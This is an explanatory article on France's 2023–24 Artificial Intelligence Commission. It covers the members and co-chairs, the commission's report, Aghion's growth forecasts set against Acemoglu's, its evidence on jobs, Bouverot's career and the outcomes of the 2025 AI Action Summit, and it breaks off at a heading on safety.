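# The members and co-chairs of France's Artificial Intelligence Commission

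## How the commission was formed and who sat on it

The Artificial Intelligence Commission (*Commission de l'intelligence artificielle*) was a temporary body that advised the French government on AI policy. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne launched it on 19 September 2023. Its fifteen members included two co-chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure (ENS), a higher education institution in Paris. The commission delivered 25 recommendations to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. Seven of the fifteen members came from business, including senior scientists at Google and Meta and the founder of the French AI company Mistral. Critics have disputed the commission's advice for that reason.

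Borne first called the commission the "generative AI committee". Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound or code after training on large quantities of existing material. The commission's report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), explains that a language model breaks a sentence into short units called tokens, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and builds its answer one token at a time. Most generative AI tools are built on a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks. An open model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and reuse under its licence. The commission treated openness as a matter of degree, since a developer can release the parameters but withhold the training data, or attach conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, allowed commercial reuse except in services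 with more than 700 million users.

When the commission began work, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, a regulation that sets obligations for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to have them assessed before sale.

### The mandate

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, bringing generative AI to the general public less than a year before the commission was formed. The French government first sought ethical advice on generative AI. In February 2023 the digital minister asked the national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) for an opinion, and the committee responded in July with recommendations on the design, study and governance of generative systems (CNPEN, 2023).

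Borne's own initiative focused more on the economy. She promised it on 28 August 2023 at the Rencontre des Entrepreneurs de France, an annual gathering of employers. Three weeks later, her office explained the reasons for it in a press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023). Her office wrote that generative AI raised questions of ethics, productivity, work and industrial sovereignty, and that France could not win the contest for sovereignty without mastering the algorithms. It called for training more people in France, investing in French innovation, and regulating each sector to prevent abuses. The members had six months to propose concrete ways to adapt the national AI strategy. Aghion added that they would study employment, growth and inequality, as well as how industrial policy could close the gap with American and Chinese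 investment.

The government had therefore set the direction before the first meeting. Members later said their task was to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", and nobody had asked them whether France should pursue that goal. The report's strong support for investment comes partly from that brief, and different members would probably have expressed some of it too.

The strategy the commission had to adapt went back to Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament who reported to the government in March 2018. Villani had presided over OPECST, the parliamentary office that evaluates scientific and technological choices, which had already produced a report on AI in 2017, according to minutes of the Assemblée nationale. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, divides what followed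 into a first phase from 2018 to 2022 and a second from 2023 to 2025. So the commission started work when the second phase had just begun.

Bouverot and Aghion explained to members of parliament on 26 March 2024 how the commission's report related to Villani's (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). Bouverot praised Villani's work and said the commission had consulted him, but she thought France now had to move faster and spend more. The state had committed about €3 billion over eight years. The commission repeated some of Villani's advice, for example that universities should add AI modules to courses in other subjects.

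### The fifteen members

The posts below are those that Borne's office gave on the day of the appointment, with a few words of explanation added.

| Member | Post on 19 September 2023 | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google | Industry |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer at the sports retailer Decathlon; co-chair of the OECD's group of AI experts | Industry |
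| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive of the software company Dassault Systèmes | Industry |
| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI (no employer given) | Industry |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta | Industry |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder of Mistral | Industry |
| Cédric O | Consultant; former secretary of state for digital affairs | Industry |
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist specialising in innovation | Research and law |
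| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board of the ENS | Research and law |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor; member of the culture ministry's copyright council (CSPLA) | Research and law |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of the Paris Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (PRAIRIE), at the computer science institute Inria | Research and law |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher | Research and law |
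| Gilles Babinet | President of the Conseil national du numérique, the national digital council | Public body |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary of CFDT Cadres, a trade union for managers and professionals | Union and civil society |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder of the Open Government Partnership (OGP) | Union and civil society |

The grouping follows each person's main occupation on that day. Julia counts as industry because he then worked for the carmaker Renault. Several people would fit a second group. Boujemaa could be placed with the public bodies for her role at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and Bensamoun could be placed there for her seat on a ministry's council. Cédric O had left government for consulting. Ryl ran a research institute inside a public body. Bouverot chaired the board of a public institution but had made her career in companies.

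With those caveats, industry was the largest group but not a majority, with seven of the fifteen members. That group was very varied. Mensch's company sold general-purpose models and was less than five months old at the time, while Decathlon is a retailer. Mensch told members of the Assemblée nationale that he and two co-founders had set up his company on 28 April 2023. Only one of the fifteen members came from a trade union.

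### The members from outside the AI industry

Among these members, Alexandra Bensamoun, a professor of private law at Université Paris-Saclay who specialises in intellectual property and digital law, had the best documented role. On the day of the appointment, the Ministère de la Culture (2023) announced a separate group of five experts on AI in the cultural sector and made her responsible for bringing its work to the commission. The group's other members were the economist Antonin Bergeaud, the musician Benoît Carré, the broadcasting executive Bruno Patino and Marion Carré, whose company supplies AI to museums and other cultural institutions. Its subjects included copyright, the reliability of information and the effect of AI on creative jobs.

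Rights holders were pressing the same issues from outside the commission. Ten days after it was installed, creative industry organisations wrote to Borne in the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles' *AI ACT* (2023), asking for AI that respected literary and artistic property. The commission's report has a chapter on artistic creation, a recommendation on training for creative professions and another on applying the AI Act's transparency rules for training data. Bensamoun was an obvious person to convey these concerns to the commission, but the ministry's announcement shows only that she was to contribute the group's work, not that she wrote any of these passages. Bergeaud's contribution is easier to trace, because the commission credited him with calculating how exposed artistic professions are to automation.

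Franca Salis-Madinier handled European affairs, digital technology, AI and whistleblower protection for the union CFDT Cadres. The commission devoted its third recommendation to "social and professional dialogue", the French term for negotiation and consultation between employers and workers' representatives. It complained that workers had little say in technological choices, but budgeted nothing for the proposal. The topic is close to her union work, though the commission did not attribute the proposal to any member.

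Isabelle Ryl came from public research and directed PRAIRIE, an interdisciplinary institute. The commission proposed doubling public resources for AI research and channeling part of the increase through such institutes, so she had an institutional, though not commercial, interest in that advice.

Gaël Varoquaux, also a computer scientist, co-created scikit-learn, a widely used free software library for machine learning, so he knew from practice how open software develops. The commission firmly recommended that France support open AI systems and the capacity of outsiders to inspect them. Nothing in the report links this recommendation to him in particular, and other members had their own reasons to favour it.

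Gilles Babinet led a council on digital policy in general. Senators questioned him about AI in public services before they heard the commission's chairs. He has also argued publicly for using AI for ecological purposes. A recruitment examination for senior local officials, CNFPT's *3ème concours d'administrateur territorial* (2025), included his column on this theme from the newspaper *Les Echos* of 13 May 2024, alongside extracts from Villani's report. The commission had made a similar recommendation two months before the column, but again did not name a member as its source.

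Martin Tisné brought experience in government transparency. He helped found the Open Government Partnership (OGP), an international partnership in which governments commit to openness and citizen participation, and reviewers assess those commitments. He later had a role in the AI Action Summit that France hosted in February 2025.

None of these six appears on the published list of members of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum), the government advisory council that Bouverot now co-chairs. She is the only one of the commission's fifteen members on the council, though Bergeaud, from the culture group, also sits on it.

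### How they worked

Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the members. Rapporteurs, usually officials or economists, research and draft for a commission without being members of it. Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc were the general rapporteurs. One of the other thirteen, Louis-Charles Viossat, is an inspector general of social affairs, a senior official who examines public policy for the government. Two years later he co-wrote an official report on AI in public administration with Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026). Another, Simon Bunel, had written a study with Aghion on how industrial machinery affects employment, which the commission cited in its chapter on jobs. The rapporteurs did much of the drafting and some had their own links to the chairs, though outside critics tend to look at the list of members.

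Members and rapporteurs met every Friday at the Collège de France, where Aghion taught, and held 23 plenary sessions. They also heard about 600 experts and interested parties, and another 200 contacted them unprompted. Hearing 600 people in six months means more than twenty a week, so the full commission can hardly have attended most of the hearings. The English edition of the report has no annex naming the people heard, so its readers cannot tell how many of the 600 worked for AI companies and how many for unions, consumer groups or universities.

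The public gave its views between mid-December 2023 and mid-January 2024 through Agora, a mobile app that the government had launched nine days after it installed the commission. Users can put questions to ministers and answer consultations on subjects that ministers choose, according to Service-Public.fr's *Agora, an app for direct dialog between citizens and government* (2023). The Open Government Partnership's review, *Develop mass citizen consultation on major public policy challenges*, rated the ambition of France's commitment to mass consultation through Agora "Low".

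The commission received 6,917 replies, which it rounded to 7,000 in its key figures. Respondents asked above all for information and training about AI at work, and most did not fear that AI would destroy or devalue their jobs. The commission acknowledged in a footnote that they did not fully represent the French population and that more men than women had answered. Blue-collar workers and people in intermediate occupations were more worried about their jobs, and women were more worried than men, so a sample with too many men probably understates the concern. The commission also quoted a representative Ipsos survey in which 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in the development of AI, but it did not propose one.

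### The report and its "majority consensus"

The 25 recommendations would cost €27 billion over five years, or about €5 billion a year. Technological and industrial investment would take 45%, including €7.7 billion for a European AI chip industry, the largest single item. Another 35% would go to AI in public services, health and schools. The rest would mostly fund training, research and AI adoption by businesses. The members also wanted easier access to personal data for innovation, fewer administrative constraints on public AI researchers, closer monitoring of market concentration and a World AI Organization to set binding standards. Seven of the recommendations were priorities, according to SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), an announcement from the Sorbonne's AI centre.

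The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote that its members had given "their general approval to the report and recommendations, which represent a majority consensus". The phrase "majority consensus" is awkward because consensus normally means that no participant maintains an objection, while a majority implies that someone may have disagreed. The commission published no votes or dissenting opinions in the report and did not mark any recommendation as contested. Members could truthfully have given "general approval" to the package while disagreeing with some of its proposals.

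The members said they had debated the benefits and risks of open access, and they concluded that open foundation models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. Google, where Barral was a senior scientist, kept its PaLM 2 model closed at the time, while Meta, where LeCun was a senior scientist, let developers download Llama 2. The text does not show whether the two disagreed or whether either persuaded anyone.

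The members' positions also cannot be inferred from their employers'. The government appointed members and rapporteurs "in a personal capacity", so in principle LeCun did not speak for Meta, and Salis-Madinier did not speak for her union. The commission declared that it had deliberated independently of the executive and legislative branches, but it made no equivalent statement about companies.

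## Philippe Aghion and the commission's economic forecasts

Philippe Aghion's influence on the 2024 report is easier to trace than that of most other members. In its chapters on growth and jobs, the commission cited his papers and used calculations by economists who have published with him. He teaches at the Collège de France, the business school INSEAD and the London School of Economics. In October 2025, he and the Canadian economist Peter Howitt shared half of the Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth through creative destruction. The economic historian Joel Mokyr won the other half.

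### Growth through creative destruction

Creative destruction is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's name for the process in which new products and methods drive out old ones. Aghion and Howitt published a mathematical model of this process in 1992. In the model, firms pay for research in the hope of improving on an existing product. A firm that succeeds takes the market from the incumbent and earns monopoly profits until another firm displaces it. If n people work in research, each makes an average of λ innovations a year, and each innovation multiplies productivity by γ, then the economy grows at an average rate of λ × n × ln γ. If an innovation arrives every five years and raises productivity by 10%, growth averages about 1.9% a year.

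Aghion's argument about AI and competition starts from the premise that firms would not pay for research without the prospect of monopoly profits, but that a firm already earning them has a strong incentive to keep newcomers out.

AI can take over tasks in producing goods and services, so that each worker produces more. If the gain is eventually 10%, growth speeds up while firms adopt the technology, then returns to its old rate, leaving output 10% higher than it would have been. AI can also take over research tasks, which raises λ, the rate at which innovations arrive. Growth then stays faster for as long as λ stays higher. Some economists would not expect this to last. If ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, better research tools may only offset the growing difficulty.

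The French Artificial Intelligence Commission made the same distinction. Its examples of AI in research were AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which suggests new materials. It warned that scientists would still have to test GNoME's 2.2 million candidate materials in the laboratory. It called the size of the lasting effect "impossible to quantify", so its forecast covers only the temporary gain from automating production.

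### How the commission reached €250 to 420 billion

The commission forecast that French GDP would be €250 to 420 billion higher in 2034 with AI than without it. It assumed that AI would speed up productivity growth by as much as an earlier technology had, rather than estimating the effect from what AI systems can do.

Aghion published the historical figures three months later with Simon Bunel, one of the commission's rapporteurs. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) showed that labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when electricity was spreading through factories, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 to 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, the period of computers and the internet, a difference of 0.8 points.

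The commission added these differences to France's expected growth of 1.35% a year. Starting from a GDP of €2.7 trillion, close to the actual level in 2022 and 2023, ten years of compound growth reproduces its range:

| Case | Growth a year | GDP after ten years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.35% | €3.09 trillion | – |
| AI matches digital technology in the US | 2.15% | €3.34 trillion | €250 billion |
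| AI matches electricity in Europe | 2.65% | €3.51 trillion | €420 billion |

The gain is the gap in the tenth year, not the total over the decade. Aghion rounded the two cases when he told OPECST on 26 March 2024 that growth might rise by about 1% a year for ten years. An extra point of growth a year gives about €320 billion by the same calculation. The commission's summary went further, saying growth "could double", which is true only in the electricity case. In the digital case, growth rises by about 60%.

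The American comparison fits France badly. The commission complained that France had gained little from digital technology, citing growth in wealth per head of 14% between 2001 and 2022, against 29% in the United States. It still used the American gain as its low case. If France adopted AI as slowly as it had adopted earlier digital tools, the result would fall below the bottom of the range. For the electricity comparison, Aghion and Bunel left out the years 1914 to 1920 so that the war and its aftermath would not distort the data. But France was still rebuilding in the 1920s, so electricity probably does not account for all of the 1.3 points.

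The commission assumed the gains from AI would begin in 2024, although it noted that electricity took some twenty years to raise productivity because factories first had to replace a central drive shaft with separate motors. It expected a shorter delay for generative AI because it is easier to deploy. Aghion and Bunel later put electricity's delay at about thirty years and started the count for AI from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, which also led them to expect gains within a few years. If both counts are acceptable, the analogy with electricity cannot date the gains very precisely.

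Aghion used the forecast to defend the plan's cost of €5 billion a year for five years. He told members of parliament that investing in AI would bring growth that would later allow France to repay its public debt, and that countries which had stayed out of past technological revolutions had declined economically and fallen under foreign domination. But the forecast compares a France with AI to a France without it, and French firms would adopt a good deal of AI even if the government ignored every recommendation. The commission did not estimate how much of the forecast €250 to 420 billion its plan would produce.

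### Why Daron Acemoglu's estimate is ten times lower

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, expects far less. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), he estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. He multiplied four numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using it would be profitable, the labour cost it would save on them, and labour's share of the value produced. Aghion and Bunel kept his formula and changed three of the numbers.

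| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **9.7** |

The result is 0.07 points a year for Acemoglu and 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel. Acemoglu's first two numbers together imply that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists this share next to his growth estimate. A gain of 0.7% would be worth roughly €22 billion to France in 2034.

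Aghion and Bunel's best argument concerns profitability. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, so he in effect assumed that AI would not get cheaper for a decade. The same study's projections suggest that the share would reach about 50% if computing costs fell by 22% a year, the recent trend, and about 80% if they fell by half each year. Acemoglu's assumption looks hard to defend because computing has been getting cheaper for decades.

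Their 60% figure for exposure is weaker, and it accounts for about half of the gap. It comes from an International Monetary Fund study that measured how far AI overlaps with the abilities people use in their jobs. Aghion and Bunel acknowledged that the study does not give a share of GDP, but assumed that the share would be similar. A job can rank as highly exposed even if AI cannot help with many of its tasks, so the 60% figure probably overstates the share of work affected. Two studies of individual tasks found 18.5% and 19.9%.

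The estimated cost savings depend on which experiments are included. Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's both use a trial with professional writing tasks, where productivity rose by 40%, and a study of customer service agents. Aghion and Bunel added a trial in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu had excluded it because he considered the programming task too narrow to represent a whole job. For the customer service agents, Aghion and Bunel used the gain after several months, about 25%, while Acemoglu used the 14% gain from the first month.

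Aghion and Bunel called 0.68 points their median estimate, but they got it by multiplying three values picked from wide ranges. By their own account, the lowest values give 0.07 points a year and the highest give 1.24. They noted that 0.68 was of the same order of magnitude as the commission's forecast, but both had worked on that forecast, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. But the commission's low case was 0.8 points, more than ten times the low case that Aghion, its co-chair, published within three months.

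### The study of French firms

The commission converted productivity gains into GDP gains by assuming no matching change in employment, so its growth forecast depends on its claim about jobs. It based that claim largely on its own study of French firms, which used a survey by INSEE, the national statistics institute. The study compared 321 firms that first adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that still had not. Employment had followed similar trends in both groups before adoption, but afterwards it grew faster in the firms that adopted AI, mainly because they created new posts. Aghion told OPECST that adopting firms were "net creators of jobs".

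Firms that used AI for administration or marketing cut jobs in the "intermediate administrative and commercial professions", a French statistical category between clerks and managers. Aghion told members of parliament about these losses too, and called for retraining.

A later version of the study, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), followed 232 adopters and 636 non-adopters from 2014 to 2022. It compared each firm with its own past and with other firms in the same industry and year, a method called difference-in-differences. Employment and sales each rose about 5% more in the adopting firms. Jobs that earlier researchers had classed as easy for AI to replace also grew, especially where firms used AI for production or computer security. These jobs shrank slightly where firms used AI for administration. In an online appendix, Aghion and colleagues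 reported that the mix of occupations inside the firms hardly changed on average.

The firms that adopted AI had 108 employees on average, against 35 for the others, and three times the share of engineers. A growing company might buy AI software and hire staff for the same reason, such as a rise in orders, and the authors acknowledged that their method could not rule this out.

Applying the result to the whole country creates a bigger problem. Suppose two rival firms have 100 employees each. If one adopts AI and takes customers from the other, it might grow to 105 while its rival shrinks to 95. The comparison would show a ten-point advantage for the adopter, even though total employment had not changed. Creative destruction works this way, and the commission admitted that competitors were likely to lose jobs. Aghion did not repeat that caveat in Parliament. The 2025 version also includes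 only firms with data for every year, so it leaves out any that closed during the period, perhaps because they lost business to a rival with AI.

The study also does not cover generative AI, the technology that prompted the government to set up the commission. The firms adopted their systems by 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Evidence since then is mixed, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). One team that combined surveys with official records detected no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and could rule out changes larger than about 1%. Another team used payroll data and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13% in relative terms.

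### Did the commission select its evidence on jobs?

Pause IA, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, published a counter-report called *IA : nos craintes pour la France*. The group accused the commission of, among other things, using evidence on jobs selectively.

The charge is partly right. To extend its argument from single firms to the whole economy, the commission relied on American research. It described one study, which found that AI adoption was associated with higher employment across industries. When Aghion and his co-authors presented their own work in January 2025, they listed two more American studies. Both compared local labour markets. One found an effect close to zero, and the other found a negative effect. Both studies predate the commission's report, but its chapter on jobs doesn't mention them.

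The commission also read some results too favourably. In the study of customer service agents, those with an AI assistant were less likely to resign. The commission conceded that the authors had found no effect on total employment, yet concluded that their work "suggests a positive effect" on it. It drew a similar conclusion from an International Labour Organization estimate that AI could assist 13.4% of jobs and automate 5.1%. These percentages describe what AI could do in existing jobs and do not show how many people employers will hire.

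The commission acknowledged that freelancers on an American platform had lost work and income after the release of ChatGPT, and that the International Monetary Fund considered about 30% of jobs open to a high degree of automation. It also warned that some professions might disappear. But the evidence did not justify the confidence of its overall conclusion that AI "should have a positive overall effect on the number of jobs".

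### The threat from dominant firms

Aghion has consistently warned that a few large companies could block the gains from AI. His example is Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. In his account, these firms helped American productivity grow faster between 1995 and 2005, but weak competition policy then let them control whole sectors and discourage new companies from entering, which slowed growth. Other economists blame the slowdown on faulty measurement or think that digital inventions mostly improved entertainment. The commission mentioned both views but called Aghion's explanation "more convincing", citing one of his papers in support.

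Aghion thinks the danger is greater with AI because the same companies dominate from the start. They control much of the data and computing power that newcomers need, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft lead the market for cloud computing. He asked Parliament to support extending the Digital Markets Act, an EU law against abuses by the largest online platforms, to the whole AI supply chain. He also argued that open models make it easier for new firms to enter. He wanted governments to subsidise AI and police competition, and objected to treating these as alternatives.

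This part of the advice was inconvenient for Google and Meta, although each had a senior scientist on the commission. It follows directly from research Aghion published before he was appointed.

### His views in 2025 and 2026

Aghion's general position has changed little since the report. In an article for the business school IESE, written after the AI Action Summit of February 2025, he described himself as "cautiously optimistic" about employment, productivity and growth. El Deber's *Nobel de Economía defiende que la IA destruirá empleos pero acabará* (2026) contrasted him with colleagues who expect AI to eliminate jobs without raising growth much. He answered that AI could increase growth and employment if governments chose the right policies.

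His numbers have changed more. *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (Chen, 2026) reports a talk he gave by video to a conference in Shanghai in September 2026. He called 0.68 points a year a lower limit and added at least 0.4 points for AI's help in producing new ideas, for a total of 1.08. In 2024 he had considered the effect on ideas too difficult to quantify. The total is close to the "about 1%" he gave Parliament, but that figure covered only the automation of production, while the new one includes research. Calling 0.68 a lower limit is also hard to reconcile with his paper with Bunel, where the range began at 0.07.

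He has also become more specific about the risks. According to ScienceNet's report of the same talk, he warned that careless use of AI could produce a generation unable to calculate or to concentrate on reading. He wanted schools to keep some lessons free of AI. In 2024 he had asked schools to teach children about its good and bad uses.

Two months later he told an audience in Brussels that AI was speeding up both job losses and job creation, according to BriefTea's *Nobel economist Aghion says AI can grow Europe's economy*. He recommended Denmark's combination of flexible employment rules and generous support for the unemployed, which he had also recommended to the French Parliament in 2024.

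## Anne Bouverot, from company executive to AI envoy

Aghion shaped the commission's economic argument, and his co-chair Anne Bouverot took its proposals abroad. She had trained in AI, run companies and sat on corporate boards. On 29 March 2024, sixteen days after the commission delivered its report, President Macron chose her to organise the AI Action Summit.

### From computer science to company boards

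Bouverot studied mathematics and computer science at the ENS and holds a doctorate in AI, according to Fondation Abeona's *Anne Bouverot*. She completed the doctorate in 1991 and went into telecoms. According to Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* (2026), she spent more than twenty years at Orange, the French telecoms company. That figure must include her time at companies in which Orange, then called France Télécom, held a stake. She began as an IT project manager at Telmex in Mexico and worked for the business networks Global One and Equant before taking senior posts at Orange itself.

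In 2011 she became director general of the GSMA, the association of the world's mobile operators, where she started a programme to bring more women into the industry. Her executive job closest to AI began in August 2015, when she moved to Morpho, which sold fingerprint and face recognition to governments and companies. Elaia's *Anne Bouverot* puts Morpho's revenue at €2 billion.

After Morpho she worked mainly as a company director and adviser. Cellnex, a Spanish company that owns mobile phone masts across Europe, announced on 27 March 2023 that its board had made her non-executive chair (Cellnex, 2023). It announced on 1 October 2024 that she was leaving to concentrate on the summit (Cellnex, 2024). She therefore chaired a listed company throughout the commission's work and for her first six months as the President's envoy.

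She also chaired Technicolor Creative Studios, a visual effects and animation company. Its *Point sur la gouvernance suite au refinancement* (2023) names her as chair of a smaller board on 16 June 2023, three months before the commission began. BroadcastPro ME's *Technicolor Group appoints Marc-Antoine d’Halluin as Chairman of Board* (2024) reports the choice of a new chair after a meeting on 22 May 2024. She probably stayed until about then, though neither gives the date she left. Some biographies date this post from 2019, but the company separated from its parent, Technicolor, only in 2022, so the earlier years must refer to the parent.

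Her links to investors are harder to date. She became a senior adviser to the private equity firm TowerBrook in 2018, and the firm's online profile, *Anne Bouverot*, dates from when she chaired Cellnex. The venture capital firm Elaia calls her an "Independent Board Member" without saying when she served. In 2019 she also joined the board of Ledger, which makes devices for securing cryptocurrency. The Prairie Institute's *Bouverot Anne*, another profile from her Cellnex years, says she advised several technology companies but names no clients.

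Cellnex rents space on its masts to mobile operators, so it had little to gain directly from the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's advice. The advice was more relevant to Technicolor Creative Studios, because the commission recommended faster adoption of AI in culture and the media and noted that studios already used AI for visual effects. But it did not mention Technicolor in that passage, and it wanted to help small firms keep up with large groups. The unnamed clients and the investment firms' holdings matter more for judging her interests, because either could have included AI companies.

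Bouverot has also chaired the board of the École normale supérieure (ENS) since July 2022. The board's minutes, *Réunion du conseil d'administration* (2023), show her presiding on 12 December 2023, midway through the commission's work. In 2018 she and Tanya Perelmuter founded Fondation Abeona, which studies how AI affects society and fairness. The foundation created a visiting chair in AI and social justice at the ENS, first held by the US-based scholar Kate Crawford, and helped launch an introductory online AI course that more than 300,000 people have taken.

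### What she told Parliament

On 26 March 2024 Bouverot and Aghion presented the report to OPECST and the Senate's foresight delegation. She began with the speed of change, noting that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days, while Instagram had needed two and a half months and Netflix three and a half years. She described the commission's attitude as "reasoned optimism" (*optimisme raisonné*), saying that AI carried social and environmental risks but could also bring France growth, jobs and social benefits. She warned that society had noticed some of the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

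She then singled out seven recommendations:

1. Train the whole country in AI, from nursery school to continuing education at work.
2. Invest heavily in digital companies and in the transformation of other firms, through a "France & AI" fund.
3. Make France and Europe a major centre of computing power.
4. Change the rules on personal data to support innovation while still protecting citizens.
5. Promote French culture, so that developers do not train models mainly on English-language material.
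6. Experiment with better working conditions for public AI researchers, to keep them from leaving for American companies.
7. Start a diplomatic initiative for the world governance of AI, using the summit that France was about to host.

This list closely follows the six lines of action in the commission's summary, with personal and cultural data as separate items, so it is weak evidence of her own preferences. Her answers to questions were more personal. On computing power, she recounted a conversation with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had urgently needed another supercomputer from Microsoft when ChatGPT became popular. Bouverot concluded that French researchers and companies needed access to large machines but should also look for cheaper methods, such as sharing capacity and building smaller models.

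On health data, she wanted to end the requirement for researchers to get authorisation in advance from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and to rely on later checks instead. Otherwise, she said, France might have to use health tools developed by others. This is hard to reconcile with her warning about social networks, where the problem was that checks came late. She proposed to keep the CNIL's protective role and give it more resources, but patients would still depend on it to find abuses after they had happened.

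When a senator asked about deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, Bouverot recommended watermarks to identify AI-generated videos, penalties for fraudulent or anti-democratic use, and public education. She also mentioned a new institute on AI and society, which the ENS and Université Paris Dauphine had created "in complete independence" from the large technology companies. She chaired the board of the ENS, as the Senate delegation's president had mentioned when introducing her.

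She wanted the authorities to apply the AI Act as simply as possible, with advice from companies and independent public researchers. She regretted that the commission had not been able to cover the environment better, and blamed a shortage of data. She asked the members of parliament whether the commission could follow up on its recommendations, perhaps every six months. Three days later, Macron gave her a chance to pursue the seventh recommendation herself.

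### The plan for a World AI Organization

The commission counted at least fifty international AI initiatives but thought none amounted to real governance, because they were scattered and produced only analysis, declarations or recommendations. It proposed that a coalition of countries establish a World AI Organization by treaty. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems and their audits, assess the state of scientific knowledge on AI as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, and choose priorities for projects of worldwide benefit.

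States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and individual representatives of researchers, private organisations working in the general interest, companies, and territories would hold the rest. The commission rejected the model of air transport, where airlines have their own standard-setting association alongside a UN agency, because a few large AI companies would carry too much weight. It suggested giving the work on standards to a separate, largely autonomous body to win the confidence of everyone involved.

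The financing could still have given the large companies extra influence. States would pay half of the organisation's costs and the non-state members the other half. Companies can usually afford much more than universities or charities, so they might have paid most of the non-state share. The commission did not say how the four groups would divide the costs.

An International Fund for Public Interest AI would spend around €500 million a year on free and open AI services, independent research and innovation in fields such as health. The commission kept it separate from the organisation to prevent a conflict of interest between setting standards and handing out money. Under the third proposal, "1% AI", everyone investing significantly in computing power would commit 1% of it to developing countries. Bouverot had hinted at this in Parliament when she said international governance might include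 asking the large cloud companies for a "societal contribution".

### What the summit delivered

Five days before the summit opened, Bouverot described her plans for it to the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee (*Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris*, 2025). She wanted people to understand and try AI, and had a "clear" economic aim of putting France and Europe on the world map. She promised a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition for sustainable AI. The committee's chair put the foundation's budget at €2.5 billion over five years, which matches the €500 million a year the commission had proposed. In her opening presentation, she did not mention a World AI Organization or the 1% mechanism.

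France and India co-chaired the summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The three proposals fared very differently:

| Proposal in the 2024 report | Outcome at the summit |
|---|---|
| World AI Organization with binding standards | No organisation; a non-binding declaration |
| Public-interest fund of €500 million a year | A foundation, Current AI, with an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years |
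| 1% of computing power for developing countries | No such commitment; the declaration called for narrower digital divides |

Current AI is the clearest case of a commission proposal that became an institution. After sitting on the commission, Martin Tisné served as the summit's envoy for public-interest AI and founded Current AI. He also led the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative that backed Current AI. Other backers included the French government, foundations, Google and Salesforce. Tisné's role in founding Current AI is well documented, but the commission did not record who first suggested the fund. The initial funding was about 16% of the five-year target.

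The coalition for sustainable AI, launched with the UN's environment and telecoms agencies, addressed a subject that Bouverot had admitted the commission treated poorly. Macron also announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, more than 250 times the initial funding of Current AI. The investment was largely for data centres, which fitted the commission's aim of making France a centre of computing power.

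About sixty countries and international bodies endorsed the declaration, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on world governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In 2024 the commission had hoped that France could act as a "point of equilibrium" between the United States and China. An organisation with binding standards had little prospect of success without the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

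The declaration instead welcomed existing initiatives by the UN, the OECD and others, which were the kind of non-binding efforts the commission had considered inadequate. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel resembles the commission's proposal for assessing scientific knowledge, but it cannot impose standards on AI developers.

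### The argument over safety

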